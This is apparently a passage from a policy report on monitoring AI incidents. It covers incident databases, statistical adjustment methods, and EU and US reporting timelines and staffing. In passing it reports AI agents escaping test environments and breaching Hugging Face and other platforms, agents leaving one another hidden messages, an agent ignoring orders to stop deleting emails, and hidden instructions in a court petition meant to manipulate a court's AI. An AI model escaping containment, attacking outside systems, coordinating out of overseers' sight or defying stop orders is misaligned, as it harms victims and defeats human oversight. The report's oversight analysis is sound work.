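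The trade-secret argument against disclosure has weakened for some usage data but not for others. OpenAI publishes the mix of work activities in nearly 100 countries, so it would struggle to argue that disclosing such a breakdown would seriously harm its business. But it ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages, and Anthropic reports the computing cost of conversations only relative to its own average or median. Both companies seem to consider absolute figures more sensitive.

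A confidential return would let officials see the totals without showing them to competitors. Publishing the totals is harder because there are so few large hosts. If two companies served all the hospitals in a region and the government published their combined volume, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Statistical offices normally withhold any figure that one or two firms dominate. For AI, that rule would hide many of the most interesting figures, including those for sectors that depend on a single supplier. The government could still warn publicly that a sector had become too dependent on one supplier, without giving the figure or naming the company.

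## What can public incident databases show?

Regulators keep most of the reports they receive confidential, so people outside government learn about AI incidents mainly from public databases, whose entries come mostly from news coverage. These databases preserve individual cases well, but their totals are hard to interpret because they depend on how often AI causes harm, how much people use AI, what journalists cover, and how the database decides whether two articles describe the same event.

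### How cases get into the databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The database relies on people to find cases. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in spring 2026 for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions.

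Editors then decide which submissions qualify. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer. Each event normally gets one incident number, and editors attach later articles and lawsuits to the same record. But they may record a whole scam campaign as one incident and also give separate numbers to some of the scams within it.

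The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated and much larger, with about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated news. They then classify each article separately, and the group takes the most common label.
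3. A model writes a title, a summary and other details from the top three articles.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor's hazards include many things that most people would not call incidents. In September, they included a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI would crash the price of bitcoin. Hazards made up 37% of the monitor's entries in spring 2026, so its total does not measure how many times AI has caused harm.

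Researchers can also combine collections, as Globaia's timeline of AI failures does with both databases and AIAAIC, another public repository. But sources can differ even on a database's annual total. Globaia cites 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, while TechRound cites 346. One reason for such differences is that editors keep adding old cases, which changes past totals, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

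### One breach, eleven entries

The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and it is likely to record later articles as separate events. Coverage of the Hugging Face breach went on for months, and by mid-September the monitor had at least 11 entries that were wholly or partly about the breach.

Four of them retell the attack with different dates or victims. Two concern OpenAI's response, including OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), on a two-week pause in development and testing. One is about how the agents coordinated. Another, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), places the breach in trials of a new product feature, whereas OpenAI said it happened during a test of hacking ability. The other three combine the breach with separate events: escapes by Meta's and Anthropic's models,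 the takeover of the German wiki, and a copyright lawsuit over news articles.

The AI Incident Database has a single record of the Hugging Face attack, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached by late November. Counting records therefore gives the right number of attacks but too few victims. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, the agents broke into four platforms besides Hugging Face.

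Duplicates can also create a false trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025, too few to establish a trend.

Where human editors look for incidents also affects the totals. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* from May, the AI Incident Database added 109 incident IDs from February to April 2026. It added 148 in the next three months, but this 36% increase does not mean that AI became more harmful. About 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo because Atherton had searched for older cases there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

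### Why reports can triple while AI gets safer

A simple formula separates the main influences on the number of reports:

*R* = *U* × *h* × *s*

Here *R* is the number of reports, *U* is the number of times people use the system, *h* is the rate of harm per use, and *s* is the share of harms that somebody reports. In this invented example, reports triple from 20 to 60 for three different reasons:

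| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, if use grows | 50 million | 0.6 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Second year, if the press pays more attention | 10 million | 0.6 | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Second year, if the system gets more dangerous | 10 million | 3 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

The database would contain 60 reports in each case. If use grows, three times as many people are harmed even though each use is safer, so a government might still want to act. If the press pays more attention, the harm rate and the total number of harms both fall by 40%, and a government that responded to the rise in reports would be responding only to increased coverage. Only in the last case has the system become more dangerous. If the database also contained duplicate entries, the formula would need a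 fourth factor, the average number of entries per event.

For most harms, probably only a very small share of cases is reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half the cases at each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would reach the database (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%).

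Some incidents are much more likely than others to become public. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can spread online within hours. If a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises people in certain postcodes, journalists may never hear about it.

Dividing by the amount of news solves only part of the problem. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each of 14 themes as a share of coverage. This removes the effect of growing press interest in AI as a whole. But if stories about child safety stayed at 20 a month while the total rose from 100 to 200, their share would halve even if children were no safer.

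### Estimating harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate use and harm separately. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to their estimate of the number of US users of all chatbots, then applied the rates at which OpenAI's models had given undesirable answers in the company's tests.

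| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The researchers call this pattern, in which use grows and harm per use falls, *mitigating*. Their other categories are *escalating* (harm per use rises and use does not fall), *concentrating* (fewer people are exposed but harm per use does not fall) and *receding* (harm per use falls and use does not grow). Allowing roughly for uncertainty in each estimate, they put the probability of mitigating at 58.6% and escalating at 9.8%, with a 31.6% chance that the trend is too weak to classify.

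The databases contributed almost nothing to this result. The AI Incident Database contained two matching cases for 2024, compared with the estimate of 2.4 million. The fall in the harm rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which used especially difficult conversations. Both harm totals are too high if ordinary conversations went better, and the estimated fall is too large if other companies' chatbots improved more slowly than OpenAI's. The study counts bad answers, not injuries or deaths.

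It gives regulators a clear idea of what to request, since Google had not published equivalent figures for Gemini by May 2026. The method works less well for deliberate attacks. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Checking the news against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based database with official records. California requires companies that test these cars to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision records with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025.

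The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The researchers also used a set of rules to assign each month in each source to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The news-based database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California received at least one collision report every month.

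Differences in coverage may explain part of the mismatch, because the database includes Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California. But anyone relying on the database would have missed three of the five changes in trend that the same statistical method found in the official data. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Chance could easily explain that fall (*p* = 0.274), so the study does not establish that the cars became safer.

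Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than an algorithm, should interpret the data. From the individual reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal as the main turning points. Their conclusion is plausible, but they had already analysed the official collision data, so their reading was not a fair test of what experts could learn from news reports alone. A better test would be to give the reports to a panel that had never seen the official figures.

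### Methods from epidemiology and drug safety

Epidemiologists have long had to work with incomplete reports, and several of their methods could help to separate the causes of a rise.

| Method | What it estimates | Data it needs | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates per use | Reports relative to use | Use of each product, by month | Companies rarely publish totals |
| Delay correction | Recent events not yet in the database | Dates of events and reports | Searches for old cases distort the delays |
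| Attention adjustment | Reports due to publicity | A measure of press or public interest | Real harm also attracts publicity |
| Capture–recapture | The share of events reported | Two independent lists with matchable cases | News databases share sources |
| Disproportionality | Unusual concentrations of one harm | Product names and standard harm categories | A famous lawsuit can look like a real problem |

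*Delay correction* is the easiest to apply. Suppose only 40% of events normally reach a database within three months. If the database has 20 events from the latest quarter, the eventual total will probably be about 50. The correction matters for self-driving cars, where the average delay was 170 days. Without the correction, the most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were.

Researchers can adjust for use and publicity together with a regression:

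log(expected reports) = log(use) + *a* + *b* × time + *c* × attention

If *b* is positive, reports are rising faster than use and publicity can explain. Abraham and colleagues applied this kind of model to 296 deepfake incidents. They estimated use from GitHub stars, which developers give to software they like, and publicity from Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

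The shift persisted when the researchers changed the model's settings. But stars show developers' interest in a tool, and may be a poor guide to how many fakes people make with it. The researchers also used judgement to choose between two final labels from which a minister could draw opposite conclusions. The full set of rules classified the recent period as "endemic mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the underlying risk.

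*Capture–recapture* estimates the reported share by comparing two lists. If a news database has 60 incidents, insurers have 40, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The news database would therefore have found 30% of the incidents. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this assumption because they rely on many of the same newspapers. They would overlap more than independent lists, which would make the estimated total too low. Confidential reports to a regulator would make a better second list.

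Drug regulators can find possible side effects without knowing how many people take a drug. They use *disproportionality*, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem with the share for other drugs. The same comparison could be made for AI incidents. If 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot concerned self-harm, compared with 40 of 800 reports about all the others, the shares would be 15% and 5%. This threefold difference would be a reason to investigate the chatbot, but it would not prove that the chatbot was more dangerous.

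These methods also need consistent categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database because human review is becoming impractical. The tool's developers acknowledged on the AI Incident Database's blog that it still misclassifies some incidents. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for very common harms and harms that people keep private, since more news articles would not help.

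### Can the databases show whether companies monitor their systems?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of monitoring in 480 of the AI Incident Database's 1,365 records. It left out scams and other deliberate misuse, then used software to search the remaining records for keywords related to nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

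The study found no evidence, in 77.1% of the 480 incidents, of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. The monitoring complied at least partly with Article 72 in 87.5% of those 24, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found.

This difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so incidents that a company's own monitoring detected were more likely to count as compliant. The percentages also do not measure how often companies broke the law, because the sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, and a news article may not mention a company's monitoring.

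The study also can't establish that outsiders find 95% of all AI incidents, because journalists seldom write about problems that a company detects and quietly fixes. Its finding that people can rarely tell from the public record whether a company was monitoring its system is better supported. An authority with access to the companies' logs could check this for a random sample of the same cases.

### Early warning and public memory

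A well-documented case can be useful even if nobody knows how common such cases are. One recent record in the AI Incident Database describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta executive's emails despite orders to stop. Another describes hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition that were meant to manipulate the court's AI system. Developers can test whether their own agents obey orders to stop, and courts can check whether hidden instructions can manipulate their software.

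However, the warning can come only after someone has published the story. For the German wiki, that took more than three months. Statistical warnings can come much later. Abraham and colleagues dated the rise in deepfakes to March 2022 using data that ran to September 2025, so their study does not show that anyone could have spotted it at the time.

A popular database can also give weak conclusions too much authority. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. Sean McGregor, the database's founder, cites the article as an achievement in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Abraham and colleagues, including McGregor, use the same episode to argue for more careful methods.

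The databases' other main weakness is a lack of technical detail. Incident 1604 lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" among the systems involved. Its notes include a useful timeline, but investigators would still need OpenAI's logs to establish the cause. Atherton and McGregor say that the database records allegations without settling every factual claim, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles it uses. The OECD monitor's automatic labels also need checking. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face in Unprecedented Cyber Incident* classifies the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, although few lawyers would consider Hugging Face critical infrastructure.

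McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own data. He thinks fear of lawsuits holds companies back. He advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, for which they already have systems. This would be easier politically, but it would leave out most of the chatbot harms and wrongful arrests that the public databases now record.

### Who pays for the record?

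The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 but operates on a tight budget. In December its traffic exceeded what its servers could handle free of charge, and its costs rose, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor considers philanthropy unsuitable for routine maintenance and is seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI compliance services.

Sponsors would get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Their support could keep the database running, but these companies benefit commercially when customers worry about AI incidents. The database should therefore disclose what its sponsors ask for and keep them out of decisions about which cases to include. An intergovernmental organisation and a charitable foundation back the OECD monitor, though it too depends on an outside company for its news.

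Governments could help both databases at little cost by publishing the incident numbers that Sidhu and colleagues propose, at least for incidents that are already public. Cybersecurity's CVE programme does this for software flaws, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw consistently (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD could have used such a number to merge its entries on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers could also use the numbers to match public cases with confidential reports and estimate how many incidents the press misses.

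## How are the stages and dates of a monitoring scheme set?

Confidential reports could fill many of the gaps in the public databases, but only once developers have a duty to send them and an authority is ready to receive them. In the EU, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission gained that power.

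### What has to be ready

A reporting scheme needs a definition of the events to be reported, a common form, a secure way to send it, staff who can understand the answers, and a legal power to demand missing information. Companies will each decide for themselves what to report if the scheme doesn't define it, and officials cannot compare reports unless they follow the same form. A developer that has to describe an unpatched flaw in an ordinary email will probably leave out the details. A warning may go unnoticed if nobody at the authority understands the report. Officials also need legal powers to check a two-sentence report or find out why a company sent nothing.

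Legislators have to set the definition and the powers, but officials can build the rest of the scheme after the law passes. In the EU, officials built much of it after the duty had begun.

| Part of the scheme for general-purpose models | When it was ready | Compared with the start of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a serious incident | 2 February 2025 | 6 months before |
| Deadlines in days, in the Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 23 days before |
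| Reporting template | 4 November 2025 | 94 days after |
| Whistleblower channel | 24 November 2025 | 114 days after |
| Scientific panel to advise the AI Office | First met in mid-2026 | About a year after |
| Channels for complaints and for companies that build on the models | About 2 August 2026 | A year after |
| Powers to demand information and impose fines | 2 August 2026 | A year after |

The missing powers mattered more than the late template and the late advisory bodies. The template's delay probably did little damage, because a developer with an incident to report in September 2025 could have written a letter covering the nine items in the Code, which Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* dates to 10 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for the EU to set up the scientific panel and an advisory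 forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026.

### Date, size, severity and obligation

Legislators can phase in a scheme in several ways, and most laws combine them. The simplest is to set different starting dates for different groups, as the EU does for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Everyone then knows when they have to be ready, but the date may arrive before the authority is ready.

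A scheme staged by company size does not need dates set in advance for each stage. Under the state laws, a developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes subject to penalties in 2028, without a new decision by the legislature. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, although a small company can also train a dangerous model.

A scheme staged by severity starts with deaths and major damage and adds near misses later, so the authority receives few reports while it is still learning. But this means that near misses, which give the earliest warnings, become reportable last. None of the American or European laws on general-purpose models sets a date for adding them, so the narrow first stage could easily become permanent.

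Finally, a law can introduce one obligation at a time, for example by requiring reports immediately and adding fines, audits or published summaries later. The EU did this with general-purpose models.

### The EU's year without enforcement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of it applied that day. Article 113, as amended, sets the dates when each part applies (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The chapter on general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine developers of these models, was an explicit exception and took effect a year later, along with the Commission's other powers over them.

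The European Commission used the year to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. It still prefers to start with such dialogues, and has said of August 2026 that "in one important way, nothing changes". But if a dialogue fails, the AI Office can now use its legal powers, including ordering safety measures and having a model withdrawn.

The year of preparation seems to have helped the AI Office act quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after gaining that power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most of the relevant developers had also signed the Code, though some might have done so anyway.

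The Hugging Face breach shows how waiting to give regulators enforcement powers can delay an inquiry. In July, officials could not compel OpenAI to hand over its logs. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office could not demand records until 2 August, which delayed a compulsory inquiry by less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission. If the agents had attacked in September 2025, the delay would have been almost a year, and a developer might have deleted the logs by then.

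Article 113 does not settle whether the Commission can now fine a developer for failing to report an incident during that first year. A developer that failed to report one in early 2026 would no doubt argue that the Commission cannot.

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, under a provision quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. If the coding model in the clinic case had first gone on sale in the EU in June 2025, its developer might not have to report the deletion of 9 March 2027 under the Act, unless the AI Office treated version 4.1 as a new model. This is odd because an old model may be built into far more products than a newly released one.

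### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-screening software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

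The reporting duty for general-purpose models did not change. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that they would not directly affect the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models.

The Omnibus also appears to delay, in practice, the duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It postpones three sections of Chapter III but not Article 73, which is in another chapter and still has the general start date of 2 August 2026. However, one of the postponed sections contains the test for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until that test applies, it is hard to see how any company could be the provider of a high-risk system and so have to report under Article 73. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law the same way. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation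 on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too.

| Incident duty in the EU | Starts | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Models with systemic risk released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Models with systemic risk released earlier | By 2 August 2027 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
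| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Moves to the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent rules |

Many existing systems will be exempt even after these dates. If a company starts selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to the tool, including copies sold later, only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the rules apply and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including some that would make the product safer.

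The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. When the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both the model and the high-risk system, the provider will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The office must then promptly inform the authority in the provider's country. The AI Office will therefore receive reports about both the model and the product in these cases. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and a few other areas.

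The EU gave two main reasons for the delay, and the lack of technical standards is the weaker one for postponing incident reports. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, and they missed their target of August 2025. Companies need such standards to know how thoroughly to test a system or document its training data, but they can tell an authority that their product has injured somebody without them.

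The other reason was that many countries had not set up their national authorities. 高, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025. A reporting duty would have no effect without an office to receive the reports. Data Protection Report (2026) says that enforcement in general can start in practice only after a country has set up its authority.

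Legislators could have kept the original date for incident reports and sent them to the AI Office until each country was ready. The European Commission had published a draft form and guidance in September 2025, about ten months before the duty was due to begin. But its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft, so some companies would not have known whether they had to report. The AI Office might also have struggled, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A temporary duty limited to deaths and serious injuries would have reduced both problems.

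The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these systems have to comply. By contrast, the template for general-purpose models came three months late.

### American starting dates

The American states gave developers less time and attached fewer stages.

| State | Final text signed | Reporting starts | Time to prepare | First annual summary |
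|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 3 months | From January 2027 |
| New York | March 2026 | January 2027 | About 9 months | From January 2028 |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | 5 to 6 months | By January 2029 |

California had no grace period like the EU's, so its attorney general could seek penalties from the day the duty took effect. Only publication comes later, because the state emergency office has to collect a year of reports before it can summarise them. The delay also makes it harder for readers to connect an anonymous entry with a company.

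By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face breach called into question. The legislature would have to pass any change.

The White House has set much tighter dates for a voluntary scheme. On 3 December 2026, it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. This order may save time if the auditors can help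 test the draft standards, but a company could find that it has hired the wrong firm for the checks the final standards require.

These dates apply to internal controls, not incident reports. The process Emil Michael is designing for reports to federal officials could help detect failures of those controls, so the task force should link the two. For example, an auditor who finds an unreported breach of containment should know which federal office the company was supposed to tell.

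### Learning first or mandating first

In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed a slower route, in which governments start cheaply and learn from each step, because they thought it hard to predict which reporting process would work best. Officials who already catalogue AI risks would first watch public sources for evidence of harm. A government could then explore more demanding options, such as an ombudsman to whom citizens report harm, a system for collecting cases from the regulators of individual industries, or mandatory reports of major incidents.

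Requests for usage data run alongside these steps. Officials would choose a figure that might be informative, request it from companies, and use their analysis of the answers to choose the next figure. A government could therefore watch the news and request data in the same year, and require reports once it understood both better.

This route avoids writing a detailed law about events that officials have never seen. An office that has spent six months reading public cases will know, for instance, that a form needs an "unknown" option for the model's name. It will also have met the developers' engineers before the first emergency. If the data turn out to be useless, the government can stop asking for them without repealing a law.

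Public sources reveal little about developers' internal tests, where several of the most important incidents of 2026 began. A government that read every newspaper in May would not have learned that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages. Voluntary data requests would probably not have revealed this either, because officials would likely have asked for totals that did not cover the agents' behaviour.

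The pace of AI also makes a slow sequence risky. Stein and colleagues do not say how long each step should take. Suppose a government had started in January 2025, watched public sources for a year, requested data for another year, and then made reports mandatory. It would have been midway through its second step when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and its first mandatory report would have arrived in 2027. If it had combined the first two steps, it could have required reports from January 2026, the same month as California.

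Legislation can be just as slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and its proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. More than five years passed between the proposal and the day the AI Office could first enforce those rules. In Stein's study of AI agents, tools for taking action overtook tools for reading and analysing data during that time.

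An immediate mandate can fix the wrong definition in law before anyone has learned what AI incidents look like. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and the Hugging Face breach came roughly six months later. By then the duty was in force and the attorney general could enforce it, but according to the state's emergency office, the law's definition of an incident did not cover the breach.

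A government can combine the best parts of the two approaches by requiring short reports of a few clearly defined events straight away and using the iterative method to decide what to add. This narrow duty would add little work for developers, since they would have to describe only events that they should be investigating anyway. It would also give officials real cases from inside the companies, and they could learn more from these than from news stories. For this to work, the law has to let the regulator change the list of events without new legislation.

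### A schedule for a hypothetical regulator

A country could start each stage of a monitoring scheme on a fixed date or once a condition is met, such as the regulator being ready. The EU considered both approaches for its high-risk AI rules. According to Lawfare, the Commission's proposal made the length of the rules' delay depend on whether standards were ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the final dates as fixed. Fixed dates help companies plan. A condition prevents a reporting duty from starting before anyone can handle the reports, but could delay it for years if the regulator remains unready.

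Each stage in this schedule has a condition and two dates. The stage begins when the regulator meets the condition, but no earlier than the first date and no later than the second.

| Stage | Earliest and latest start | What begins | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watching | 1 March 2027 | Officials follow news, court cases and public databases, and accept voluntary reports | One office has legal responsibility and a named person in charge |
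| 2. Urgent reports | 1 June to 1 September 2027 | Large developers report deaths, serious injuries, attacks on outside systems and agents that reach the internet without permission. Officials can demand logs | The definitions and form have been public for 30 days, two developers have sent test reports through the secure channel, and a trained official is on call every day |
| 3. Fines | 1 September to 1 December 2027 | The regulator can fine developers that fail to report | Stage 2 has run for three months, and the regulator has published answers to developers' questions |
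| 4. Near misses | 1 December 2027 to 1 June 2028 | Developers send a quarterly list of lesser breaches and near misses | In a drill, staff sort 60 invented reports in a week and find all five that are urgent |
| 5. Usage data | 1 March to 1 September 2028 | Hosts send total users and the amount of text processed | Two hosts have completed a trial return using the same units, and their figures match their billing records |
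| 6. More companies | 1 June to 1 December 2028 | Businesses that run agents with access to money or patient records report serious harm | Ten small firms have completed the form without a lawyer, and health and financial regulators have agreed who handles which cases |

The regulator can demand logs as soon as compulsory reporting starts, because evidence may disappear during a delay. Fines can start three months later, which gives developers that misunderstand the form time to correct their mistakes, though they must still explain what happened.

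Agents that reach the internet without permission are in stage 2 even if they harm nobody. A schedule based only on severity would have put them in stage 4. If a law with the same intervals had passed on 1 January 2026, stage 2 could have begun as early as 1 April, and OpenAI would then have had to report the internet access that its staff noticed in late May. If the regulator had needed until the latest date, 1 July, it would have missed this warning, although the attack itself would still have been reportable. Preparing the urgent stage quickly therefore matters more than perfecting the later ones.

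The drill before stage 4 uses 60 reports because ten developers reporting at the rate of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures would send about 30 a quarter. An office that can handle twice that number has some room for a quarter with more reports than usual. If staff miss one of the five urgent reports, the regulator should find out why and repeat the drill with new examples before it invites hundreds of real reports.

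If the regulator has not met the condition for a stage by the latest date set for it, the stage should begin in a simpler form. For stage 2, developers could telephone the official on call and keep the technical evidence until the secure channel is working. For stage 4, the regulator could accept only near misses in which an agent damaged data or hid its actions. The regulator would also have to publish which condition it had missed, so that legislators could decide whether it needed more money or different staff.

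In the clinic case, the developer would have to report the patient's injury from stage 2 onward. From stage 4, it would also add the earlier failed deletion to its quarterly list, if it knew about the failure. In stage 6, the software firm, which is more likely to know, would get its own duty to report serious harm.

The regulator should review the list of events every six months, and also start a review within 30 days of any incident that causes public alarm but that no developer had to report. After the Hugging Face breach, this rule would have required a review to begin by mid-August. The regulator could immediately add an event type to the urgent list for up to a year, during which legislators could confirm or reject it. Removing an event type should take longer and require a public explanation, because developers will usually be the ones requesting it.

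## What staff, skills and technical systems does monitoring need?

California's budget for the year that began on 1 July 2026 pays for 11 posts under SB 53, and only two of them are for receiving incident reports. Whether two people are enough depends mainly on how many incidents the state wants to investigate, because an investigation takes far longer than reading a report.

### California's 11 posts

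The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million in later years. The Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, gets one manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. The budget became law on 29 June, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

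Developers had to start reporting to Cal OES in January, so the office ran the scheme for six months before this money arrived. The fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out Cal OES's costs, so legislators voted on the bill without an estimate of them. The governor's administration attributed the omission to late amendments, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

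The two Cal OES posts are for setting up a channel for incident reports and a confidential channel for developers' summaries of catastrophic risk. The budget items don't mention investigating the reports or summaries. Cal OES has 1,914 posts in all, so about one in a thousand is for AI incidents. The same budget gives California's workplace safety regulator 35 posts for a central unit to take in complaints and accident reports, though that unit will presumably handle far more cases.

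The Department of Justice looks better staffed for its role. To pursue illegal online gambling, it requested two lawyers and a legal secretary, and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight posts could handle three to five cases at once, and SB 53 is unlikely to produce more than that. California is therefore better prepared to sue a developer that fails to report an incident than to analyse the reports it receives.

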